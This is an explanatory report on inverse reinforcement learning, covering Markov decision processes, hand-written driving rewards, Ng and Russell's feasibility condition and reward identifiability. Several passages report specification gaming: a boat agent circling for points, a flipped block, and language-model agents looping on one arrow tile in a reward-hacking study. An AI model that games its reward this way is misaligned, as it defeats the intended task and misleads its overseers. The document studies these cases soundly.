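# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward function from behaviour, and how this differs from reinforcement learning and from learning artists' aesthetic judgement

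## Reinforcement learning: from a given reward to behaviour

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning concerned with learning how to act. A program tries actions, receives numbers that score how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to make their total as large as possible. Researchers have used RL to train programs that play Go, control robots and drive simulated cars. The rule that produces the numbers is called the reward function, and in RL somebody supplies it in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Other methods build a similar function from people's judgements, including artists' judgements of artworks. Both approaches use the vocabulary of RL.

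### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of an RL task is the Markov decision process. At each step of the process, the world is in some state s, and the agent (the program that makes the decisions) picks an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′. The dynamics, written P(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each possible new state.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In practice, the description of the state must include enough information to determine them. A photograph of a road is not enough, because it leaves out how fast the cars are moving.

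The reward function R assigns a number to each state. Some authors assign it to an action in a state, or to a move from s to s′, which changes the formulas more than the ideas. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. Discounting also keeps the total finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ = 0.5.

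A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. Let the agent follow a policy from some starting state and add up the discounted rewards along the way, and the result is the return:

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The dynamics and the policy may both involve chance, so the return can differ from run to run. The value V^π(s) is the average return for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the average return for an agent that starts in s, takes action a, whether or not π would select it, and follows π from then on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. At least one optimal policy exists if there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1.

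Write V and Q, without the π, for the values under an optimal policy. They obey the Bellman optimality equation. In words, the value of a state is the reward for being there, plus the discounted value of wherever the best action leads, averaged over the places it might lead. In symbols:

V(s) = R(s) + γ max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The matching formula for an action value drops the maximum, because the action is already fixed:

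Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Oh's university lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this same form, with the reward attached to the current state. The Bellman equation has V on both sides, but it is a system with one equation per state, and when γ is below 1 exactly one set of values satisfies it. Once the agent has those values, it no longer needs to plan far ahead. It can take the available action with the largest Q, because Q already includes later rewards.

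### Three states in a row

A simple example is a world with three states in a row: Left, Middle and Right. The agent can move one step left or right, and trying to move past either end leaves it where it is. The reward is 1 for being in Right and 0 for being in Left or Middle, and the discount factor γ is 0.5.

An agent in Right that keeps pressing "right" stays there and collects 1 at every step, so V(Right) = 1 + 0.5 × V(Right), which gives V(Right) = 2. From Middle, pressing "right" once leads to Right, so V(Middle) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. From Left, the same press leads to Middle, so V(Left) = 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

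This calculation assumed that "right" is the best button everywhere. The action values test the assumption:

| State | Reward | Value V | Q for "left" | Q for "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

"Right" has the larger Q in every row, so the assumption holds and always pressing "right" is optimal. Left and Middle both give zero reward, but Middle has twice the value because it is one step nearer to the only state that gives a reward. Values also depend on the policy. An agent that chose buttons by coin flip would average only 0.13 from Left, 0.40 from Middle and 1.47 from Right.

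For problems too large to solve by this kind of inspection, one standard method is value iteration, which starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. In the three-state world, the first pass gives 0, 0 and 1; the second gives 0, 0.5 and 1.5; and the third gives 0.25, 0.75 and 1.75. The largest error halves with each pass.

Value iteration needs the dynamics, which an RL agent often doesn't have, so the agent has to press the buttons and see what happens. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps a table with an estimate of every Q(s, a). After each step it moves the estimate for that state and action slightly towards R(s) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′), the reward it has just seen plus the discounted value of the best next action by its current estimates. This works only if the agent explores. Starting in Left with every estimate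 at 0, it has no reason to favour either button, and it finds the reward only after it happens to reach Right. In problems too large for a table, a neural network stores the estimates or the policy.

### Reward function and utility function

This report distinguishes the reward function from the utility function, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The reward function scores a single state, or a single action in a state, for the task. The utility function is the whole objective that a system optimises, which in RL is the expected discounted sum of rewards. In the three-state world, the reward function consists of the numbers 0, 0 and 1. Starting from Left, always pressing "right" has a utility of 0.5, and always pressing "left" has a utility of 0.

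A small change to the example shows the difference between the reward function and the utility function. Suppose that being in Left gave a reward of 0.6 instead of 0. With γ = 0.5, an agent in Left should stay there, because staying earns a total of 1.2 and walking to Right earns 1.1. With γ = 0.9, staying earns 6 and walking earns 8.7, so the agent should walk. The reward function is the same in both cases, but the utility function differs, and so does the best behaviour.

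What RL researchers call the return, utility theorists call utility, and control engineers call cost, with the sign reversed (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*). Knox and colleagues use "utility function" for the score of one trajectory (one run of states and actions), then average over runs to score a policy. Here the term refers to that average, so the two usages agree when every run of a policy comes out the same.

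### Why a reward is hard to write by hand

So far we have assumed that the reward is given. That is reasonable for Go, where the rules determine who has won, but not for driving, which is the usual example of a task without a given reward. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used driving in 2004 as a case where it may be difficult to write down how the things a driver cares about should trade off against one another. A passenger wants to arrive soon, keep a safe distance from the car ahead and not be thrown about. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, turning that into a reward function would take an exhaustive list of the behaviours that matter and a weight for each, including how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs.

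*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a recent example of a reward function written by engineers, for a comfort-oriented driving mode. When the car is below the speed limit, the function adds 1.5 times the ratio of its speed to the limit. It also adds 2 times a score for time to collision and 1.5 times a score for headway, the gap to the vehicle in front. It subtracts the square of the car's jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which a passenger feels roughly as a lurch. Further terms cover traffic rules and collisions, and a separate fast mode uses different weights.

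Each part of the formula is sensible, but in choosing the weights the designer also fixes trade-offs that few people would have an opinion about. In this formula, a jerk of about 1.2, in whatever units the simulator uses, cancels the speed reward for driving at the limit. The designer can't work out from the everyday idea of a comfortable ride whether that number should be 1.2, 0.8 or 3.

Comfort is hard to include in a reward function even before anyone weighs it against speed. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the field has no established standard for it. The industry's standard is based on vibration in the passenger's spine and varies with the passenger's age and height, so it is of little use for a car whose passengers keep changing or that has none. Nine of the publications in the review left comfort out. Two others penalised hard braking,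 which could conflict with safety when hard braking is needed to prevent a crash.

Knox and colleagues tested some published, hand-written reward functions for driving by comparing two imaginary cases. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone prefers the second. Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward in both cases for nine of the functions, and seven of those gave the higher total to the crash.

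An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a car earns 1 point per second of progress on a ten-minute trip and loses 100 points for a collision. Staying parked earns 0, while crashing halfway earns 300 − 100 = 200. Raising the penalty to 1,000 correctly ranks the crash below staying parked, at −700, but doesn't make the reward safe. A completed trip earns 600, so a policy that completes 54% of its trips and crashes halfway through the other 46% still scores about the same on average as staying parked.

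Knox and colleagues ran this break-even calculation on the same nine functions and converted the answers into kilometres per collision. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The most cautious would have approved a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, which they exempt from real-world standards.)

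One defence of lenient collision penalties is that, under a harsh one, a beginner that crashes constantly may correctly work out that its best option is never to move, and then it learns nothing. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they propose starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty as an openly temporary training aid and raising it to its true level as the driving improves. That seems right, because how bad a crash is judged to be shouldn't depend on the driver's current skill.

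Trial-and-error design helps to explain these results. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards had chosen some terms and weights, trained an agent, watched it drive, adjusted the reward and repeated the process. Weights tuned this way may suit only one algorithm and one test track, with unknown effects elsewhere. But a designer who watches the agent will probably notice a glaring loophole and patch it, and Knox and colleagues suspect that this is why they found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature.

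The best-known of many examples of a faulty reward comes from OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which the player is meant to finish the course quickly. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round it, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

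This was a success as reinforcement learning. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They blame the description of the task, not the learning algorithm. They also argue that better algorithms can make careful description more important, because a strong optimiser may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss.

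The boat went wrong because it was rewarded for intermediate steps, but rewarding only the final result can also fail. In a block-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues discuss, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent raised that face by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

A decade after CoastRunners, much the same loop has appeared in language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a text version of Boat Race, a small grid circuit. Crossing an arrow tile in the intended direction earns a visible reward, while a hidden score, not used in training, tracks real progress round the circuit. The models learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the visible reward settled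 at about 22 and the hidden score ended near 0, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models quickly find a way to get reward and never try a full lap. Their figures suggest that the reward was also partly responsible. A much larger model, which completed laps without any training on the task, received a visible reward of 24, hardly more than the 22 from the loop. If the two sets of runs are comparable, even a model that had tried a lap would have gained little by switching from shuffling back and forth to racing.

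Checks like the parked-car test catch some of these mistakes with little effort, but only because the person running them already knows which drive is better. Many people who couldn't produce the right weights for speed, distance and comfort can still drive well, and can tell a good drive from a bad one as passengers. OpenAI drew on both abilities in its suggestions for avoiding another failure like the one in the lagoon: let the system learn from human demonstrations, or let people rate what it does. A designer who can't reliably write the reward down needs another source for it.

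## Inverse reinforcement learning: from behaviour to a reward

Many skills, such as driving, are easier to demonstrate than to specify. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, Parr (2024) asks what you are optimising when you ride a bicycle.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a Markov decision process with the reward function missing. The learner gets the states, the actions, the discount factor and usually the dynamics, along with the behaviour of an expert, the person or system under observation. In the simplest version, this behaviour is the expert's whole policy, with an action for every state. More realistically, it is a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Because behaviour is evidence about a goal only if the two are connected, the learner also needs an assumption about how well the expert acts, usually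 that it acts optimally or nearly so.

IRL outputs a reward function, and *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) requires that this reward make the expert's policy optimal. All the rewards that meet this requirement form the feasible reward set. The set always includes the reward that is 0 everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it, so finding one feasible reward is trivial. An IRL method must therefore either describe the whole set or add a rule for choosing one member.

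Optimal behaviour is a strong assumption to make about people. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the program AlphaZero beats every human at chess, so even grandmasters can't be perfect optimisers. Many later methods assume that the expert can make mistakes.

### Where the problem came from

Control engineers studied this problem decades before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. Kalaba and Bellman (1963), in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, took up one version. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, stated the general problem of finding all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a policy, and a performance index is the objective that it optimises. Kalman solved the problem for the narrow class of systems with linear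 dynamics, a quadratic loss and a single control variable.

Economists study much the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's work on single choices to sequences of choices. The economist models a person as solving a Markov decision process and looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. People in the same recorded situation often choose differently, which a single optimal policy can't explain. According to Rawat and Rust, economists attribute the differences to things that the person can see and the researcher can't, while IRL researchers let the policy itself be random.

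The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the problem to machine learning in 1998. In 2000, he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterised the feasible reward set and derived three algorithms. One of their two reasons for inferring rewards was scientific. RL might model how animals and people learn, but scientists who use it that way need to know what the reward is. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, at Princeton, used IRL to study how animals find their way through a maze.

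The other, practical reason was to build agents that behave well in tasks for which nobody can write the reward. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to learn how travellers trade off things like traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Using this reward function to recommend routes improved a global measure of route quality by 16–24%.

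### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, in which there are finitely many states and the learner is given the dynamics and the expert's complete policy. Let a₁ be the expert's action in each state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and let Pₐ be the corresponding matrix for some other action a. R lists the reward for each state, and V lists the value of each state under the expert's policy.

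With the expert's actions fixed, the Bellman equation has no maximum to take and becomes V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1. Since the policy is already known, getting from rewards to values takes only linear algebra, with no search for the best action.

The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action has a higher Q in any state. Each Q is R(s) plus γ times the average value of the next state. R(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels, as Oh shows in his proof. What is left is P₁V ≥ PₐV: the expert's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

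(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

This is one inequality per state for each alternative action. The rewards are the only unknowns, and they enter linearly.

Take the three-state world again, with γ = 0.5, but suppose that we know only that the expert always presses "right". Call the unknown rewards a, b and c for Left, Middle and Right. An expert in Right collects c at every step, so V(Right) = 2c. It follows that V(Middle) = b + c and V(Left) = a + (b + c)/2. Pressing "right" has to lead somewhere at least as valuable as pressing "left" would:

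- In Left, the choice is between Middle and staying in Left, so b + c ≥ a + (b + c)/2, which simplifies to a ≤ (b + c)/2.
- In Middle, the choice is between Right and Left, so 2c ≥ a + (b + c)/2.
- In Right, the choice is between staying in Right and going to Middle, so 2c ≥ b + c, which simplifies to b ≤ c.

The inequality for Middle is redundant. If Middle is worth at least as much as Left, and Right at least as much as Middle, then Right is worth at least as much as Left. The rewards are therefore feasible exactly when b ≤ c and a ≤ (b + c)/2.

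The original rewards (0, 0, 1) satisfy both conditions, but so do (0, 0, 0), (5, 5, 5) and (−3, 2, 2). The variant with 0.6 in Left fails because 0.6 is more than (0 + 1)/2, which agrees with the earlier calculation that an agent in Left should then stay there. With γ = 0.9, the limit on a becomes 0.1b + 0.9c, and the same variant passes. So the rewards that fit a given behaviour depend on how patient the expert is, which the observer usually has to assume.

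### Choosing a reward with a linear program

Because the conditions are linear, a computer can search the feasible set efficiently with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Ng and Russell proposed two rules of thumb for choosing what to maximise. The reward should make the expert's action beat the next-best action by the widest possible margin, summed over the states. It should also be small, measured by the sum of its absolute values, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. A weight λ sets how much smallness counts relative to margin. The program also needs a cap on the size of each reward, because doubling all the rewards doubles every margin.

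In the three-state world, the margins between the Q values for "right" and "left" add up to 1.5c − 0.5b − a. If each reward must lie between −1 and 1, the program's choice depends on λ as follows:

| Weight λ on small rewards | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 1 and 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original reward appears in only one row. The top row is nearly as good, because it is the original reward doubled and lowered by 1 everywhere, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in a task that never ends. In the second row, Left is worse than Middle, though the two were equal in the original reward. The top three rows all explain the expert's behaviour, and nothing in that behaviour indicates which λ to use. A preference for few non-zero rewards suits a world we built with one rewarding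 state. It is harder to justify for a driver, who cares about several things at every moment.

For larger problems, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's average speed, and looked for the weights instead of listing a reward for every state. When the expert is known only through demonstrations, their algorithm keeps a set of comparison policies, beginning with a random one. It chooses the weights under which the expert's return exceeds those of the comparison policies by as much as possible, then uses ordinary RL to find the best policy for those weights. If this new policy earns more than the expert under the same weights, it reveals a flaw in them. The algorithm adds the policy to the set and repeats the process. Parr judges the algorithm not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

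### RL and IRL side by side

| | RL | IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Given | A reward function | An expert's behaviour and an assumption about how well the expert acts |
| Sought | A policy that earns the most reward | A reward function, or a set of them, that explains the behaviour |
| Dynamics | Often unknown; the agent learns by acting | Often known, or estimated from recordings |
| Data | States, actions and rewards, usually from the agent's own attempts | States and the expert's actions, without rewards |
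| Measure of success | Return under the given reward | No agreed measure |
| Main computation | One search for a good policy | Often a new search for each candidate reward |

IRL has no agreed measure of success, which is a practical problem. An RL researcher can compare two policies by running both and adding up the rewards, but an IRL researcher usually can't check an inferred reward this way, because the expert's true reward is unknown outside constructed test problems. Abbeel and Ng aimed for a policy that does about as well as the expert under that unknown reward, and accepted that their algorithm might never recover the reward itself. This is enough for someone who wants a system that drives well, but not for a biologist who wants to know what a bee values.

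Researchers who compare rewards directly disagree about what counts as close. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) measure how much two rewards differ in the values they give a policy, averaged over the states the policy visits. They also construct cases in which the estimated reward is at distance 0 from the true reward by an earlier measure but at distance 1 by theirs.

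The search in the last row of the table has to be repeated because a reward explains behaviour only through the policy it makes optimal. To test a candidate reward, a method must solve an RL problem to find what an agent with that reward would do, then compare that behaviour with the demonstrations. Rawat and Rust describe the usual arrangement as two nested loops, with the outer loop adjusting the reward and the inner loop solving the decision process for each adjustment.

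That soon requires a lot of computation. If six quantities describe a car's situation, each rounded to one of ten levels, there are a million states. Policy iteration, a standard exact method for solving decision processes, takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of states, and IRL may have to run it for every candidate reward.

Some methods avoid the inner loop. Ng and Russell's linear program does so because the expert's complete policy is known, which makes the values a linear function of the rewards. The economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used a related idea in 1993. They estimated the policy from recorded choices, then solved the necessary linear equations once instead of at every step, but errors in the estimated policy carry over into the estimated reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) takes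 this approach further for experts who choose better actions more often but not always. Its method trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions, then finds the reward through repeated regression, so it needs only standard supervised-learning tools.

### Is IRL harder than RL?

Zhao and colleagues approach this question by asking how much data each problem needs. They consider tasks with S states, A actions and a fixed number of steps H, and try to recover the whole set of feasible rewards, not just one. Here a reward may depend on the action as well as the state. Every feasible reward equals the value of the current state minus the expected value of the next state, minus a penalty if the expert never takes that action. The state values can be anything, and so can the size of the penalties. An accurate estimate of the dynamics and of the expert's policy therefore gives an accurate estimate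 of every feasible reward at once.

Their method for recorded data counts how often each action led to each state and which actions the expert took. It then lowers the estimated reward where data are scarce. Without that correction, a planner might choose a rarely recorded action only because its estimated reward was too high. Similar corrections are common in RL from recorded data.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the method needs at most about H⁴S²C/ε² recorded episodes for an error of ε. C measures how poorly the recordings cover the situations that matter for the evaluation. With C fixed, halving the error quadruples this bound, as does doubling the number of states, S. The bound for ordinary RL from recorded data is similar but has one fewer factor of S. The extra factor comes from recovering all the feasible rewards together. Zhao and colleagues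 therefore consider IRL no harder than standard RL in this setting, or at least not much harder.

They also prove that any method needs at least about H²SC·min(S, A)/ε² episodes, where min(S, A) is the smaller of S and A. If there are at least as many actions as states, the two results match in their dependence on S. But most tasks have far more states than actions, which leaves a gap. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, the results differ by a factor of 250, in addition to their difference in H.

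A second guarantee covers a learner that explores on its own and can ask the expert what to do. It applies only when the target error is below 1/(H⁹(SA)⁶), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a ten-step version of the three-state world. These results describe how data requirements grow in small worlds whose states and actions can all be listed. Zhao and colleagues leave experiments, and problems large enough to need neural networks, to later work.

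### Copying the expert instead

Behavioural cloning can make a machine act like the expert without inferring a reward. It treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as the correct answers. It requires no model of the dynamics, no inner loop and no assumption that the expert is any good. In the terms of *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023), a cloned policy is a descriptive model, which captures behaviour as it is, whereas a normative model specifies what would be optimal, for example under some utility function.

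The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose somebody rewires the three-state world after the recordings end, so that the "right" button moves the agent left and the "left" button moves it right. The clone keeps pressing "right", so if it starts in Left it never leaves, and its utility falls from 0.5 to 0. Once an agent that has inferred the reward (0, 0, 1) learns the new dynamics, it can work out that it should press "left", and it earns 0.5 as before.

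This is an easy test for IRL, because any feasible reward that strictly favours moving right would pass it, including most of the wrong ones. Other changes are harder to handle. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is inferred from city driving. If that reward mixes up what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, the car may do well in the city but fail in the countryside, much as a clone might.

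Economists want to infer rewards for a similar reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has hardly changed, so past behaviour gives little direct evidence of what people would do under a lower one. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners value from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how they would respond to other rates. According to Rawat and Rust, the model predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A model that only copied past purchases would have had no basis for this forecast, but the forecast does depend on the inferred preferences being right.

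Driving research offers some evidence on both points. In 2023 Yiren Lu and colleagues found that adding RL to imitation gave 38% fewer safety failures than imitation alone. This is evidence against pure copying, but it doesn't show that inferred rewards work, because the method added RL, not IRL. In a 2024 study that Rawat and Rust also cite, Zhuang and colleagues found that rewards learned by IRL guided a driving policy well in situations that were not in its training.

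A clone can also fail when its environment has not changed. It learns from the states the expert visited, but once it is in control, its own mistakes can take it to states the expert never reached, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* describe a remedy called DAgger, in which the expert repeatedly says what to do in the states the clone has reached.

IRL has some protection here, because an agent with a reward and a model of the dynamics can plan from a state where it has never seen an expert act. But the demonstrations must still contain enough information about that state's reward. If every recording of the three-state world starts in Middle, the expert never visits Left, and a reward of 0.6 for Left fits the recordings as well as a reward of 0. With γ = 0.5, however, the optimal action in Left under one reward is the opposite of the optimal action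 under the other.

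## Why behaviour alone does not determine the reward

Even if an observer has watched the expert in every state without limit and can predict its every action, many reward functions will usually still fit. Some differ in ways that never affect behaviour. Others would lead to different behaviour if the environment changed, or fit only because the observer has misjudged how the expert's goals lead to its actions.

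### Trivial rewards and changes of scale

Like the zero reward, every constant reward fits any behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call such rewards trivial and point out that some trivial rewards aren't constant. In the three-state world with γ = 0.5, suppose an agent gets 1 for moving from Middle to Right, −1 for staying in Right, −2 for moving from Right to Middle, and 0 for every other move. Every policy then earns a total of 0 starting from Left or Middle and −2 starting from Right, so the agent has no reason to prefer any move, even though the reward seems to favour reaching Right.

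An optimal expert's behaviour also doesn't determine the scale of the reward or any constant added to it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider this kind of ambiguity harmless because it doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

The scale of the reward affects behaviour if the expert makes mistakes, since an expert with more at stake will make fewer of them. But an observer who sees few mistakes can't tell whether the expert has a lot at stake or is just careful, unless the observer knows how error-prone the expert is.

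### Reward shaping

Reward shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the dynamics. They also proved that any other kind of added reward changes the best policy in some decision process.

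In RL, designers sometimes add rewards as hints to speed up learning. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example of a bad hint. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. If the hint is a difference in potential between states, the cyclist loses when riding away whatever it gained when riding towards the goal, and without discounting a full circle earns nothing from the hint.

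To see why the theorem holds, add up the discounted shaping terms along any trajectory:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Shaping therefore lowers the return by Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies from any given start stays the same.

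Klassen's slides prove the theorem from the Bellman equation instead, by showing that shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in state s. Because the subtracted amount is the same for each action, shaping preserves the margins between actions as well as their order. The proof also covers adding a constant to every reward, which is shaping with a constant potential. With γ = 0.5, setting Φ = −10 everywhere adds −5 + 10 = 5 to every reward.

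A designer can use the theorem to add hints to a reward without changing which behaviour is optimal. The theorem also means that an observer cannot identify the true reward from behaviour alone, because every potential gives a shaped version of it that fits the behaviour equally well.

### Swapping the buttons

In the three-state world, let the potential be the optimal value function, so that Φ is 0.5 in Left, 1 in Middle and 2 in Right. An agent that presses "left" in Middle then gets 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.75. The full set of shaped rewards is:

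| State | Original reward | Shaped reward for "right" | Shaped reward for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

An agent with the shaped reward doesn't have to look ahead. It presses "right" because only the other button carries an immediate penalty. An observer would see the same behaviour from an agent with the original reward.

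Suppose the buttons are swapped, as in the earlier comparison with behavioural cloning. If the agent has stored the shaped reward as a function of state and button, "right" still carries no penalty, so the agent keeps pressing it and ends up in Left. An agent with the original reward replans, as before, and ends up in Right. Both rewards fitted the recordings equally well, but after the swap the agent with the shaped reward does no better than the clone.

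This doesn't contradict the theorem, because shaping is defined on moves between states, and the swap changes which button produces which move. If the agent had stored the shaped reward as a function of the old and new states, it would get 0 for moving from Left to Middle whichever button caused the move, and would adapt correctly.

Storing the new state as well creates another ambiguity, however. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers rewards that depend on the state, the action and the next state together. Behaviour then determines at most the average reward over the next states that an action can lead to. In the original wiring, pressing "right" in Left never leaves the agent in Left, so the recordings fit any reward for that combination. After the swap, the agent gets that reward every time it presses "right"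 in Left.

### What a noisy expert reveals

An expert who never makes a mistake shows which action is best but not by how much. Much of the theory therefore assumes an entropy-regularised expert, one who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random. If the bonus has weight 1, the probability of each action is proportional to e^Q, where Q includes future bonuses. If such an expert presses "right" 73% of the time and "left" 27%, Q for "right" is higher by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

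Shaping leaves these margins unchanged, so even a noisy expert's behaviour can't reveal it. But shaping is the only part of the reward that stays hidden if the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the weight of the entropy bonus. For rewards that depend on state and action, two rewards produce the same entropy-regularised policy exactly when they differ by a shaping term, averaged over the possible next states. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002 and, in the language of IRL, to Cao and colleagues in 2021.

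If the reward depends only on the state, this can be enough to determine it almost completely. In the three-state world, shaping would then have to add the same amount for both buttons in each state. From Left the buttons lead to Left and Middle, so those two states must have the same potential. From Middle they lead to Left and Right, so those two must also match. The potential is therefore the same in all three states, and the observer can recover the state rewards up to one number added to all of them, whereas a perfect expert in the same world left a whole range of rewards open.

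So noise helps the observer identify the reward, if the observer models the noise correctly. Adversarial IRL also relies on restricting the reward to states, and tries to learn the reward and the shaping term separately. The restriction doesn't work in every environment. Kang gives the exact condition on the dynamics: only a constant potential can have a shaping term that is the same for every action in each state.

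Economists more often fix the reward of one action in each state. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost the economist supplies. Kang shows that all the other rewards then follow from the expert's behaviour, and calls the assumption a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is right as long as the environment stays the same. But if an observer of the three-state world sets the reward for pressing "right" to 0 in every state, the result is the shaped reward in the table above, which fails when somebody swaps the buttons. The fixed rewards need to be true, or at least close, for the results to predict behaviour under new conditions.

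### More environments, simpler rewards

Watching the same expert in a second environment can also expose shaping. After the button swap, an entropy-regularised expert with the original reward would mostly press "left", while one with the shaped reward would mostly press "right". Solving the equations for both wirings together determines the reward up to a constant, even if the reward depends on the button as well as the state. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute the general idea to Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who considered an observer able to watch a perfect expert under all possible dynamics. Cao and colleagues showed that combining a few environments can also reduce the ambiguity for entropy-regularised experts. Researchers can easily change the dynamics of a simulation, but not those of a real setting such as city traffic.

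An observer with only one environment can assume that the true reward is simple. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that may change from one time step to the next, which makes the ambiguity worse because there is a new potential to choose at every step. One reward that always fits is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which gives higher values to the actions the expert is more likely to take.

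Shehab and colleagues look for the reward that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each stretch of constant reward until no single reward can explain the behaviour in it. They prove that this finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time. They also look for rewards built from as few features as possible, a harder problem that they solve approximately. In small grid worlds, the rewards they recovered were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. These results support the method, but it would recover the wrong reward for an expert whose goals really did change often.

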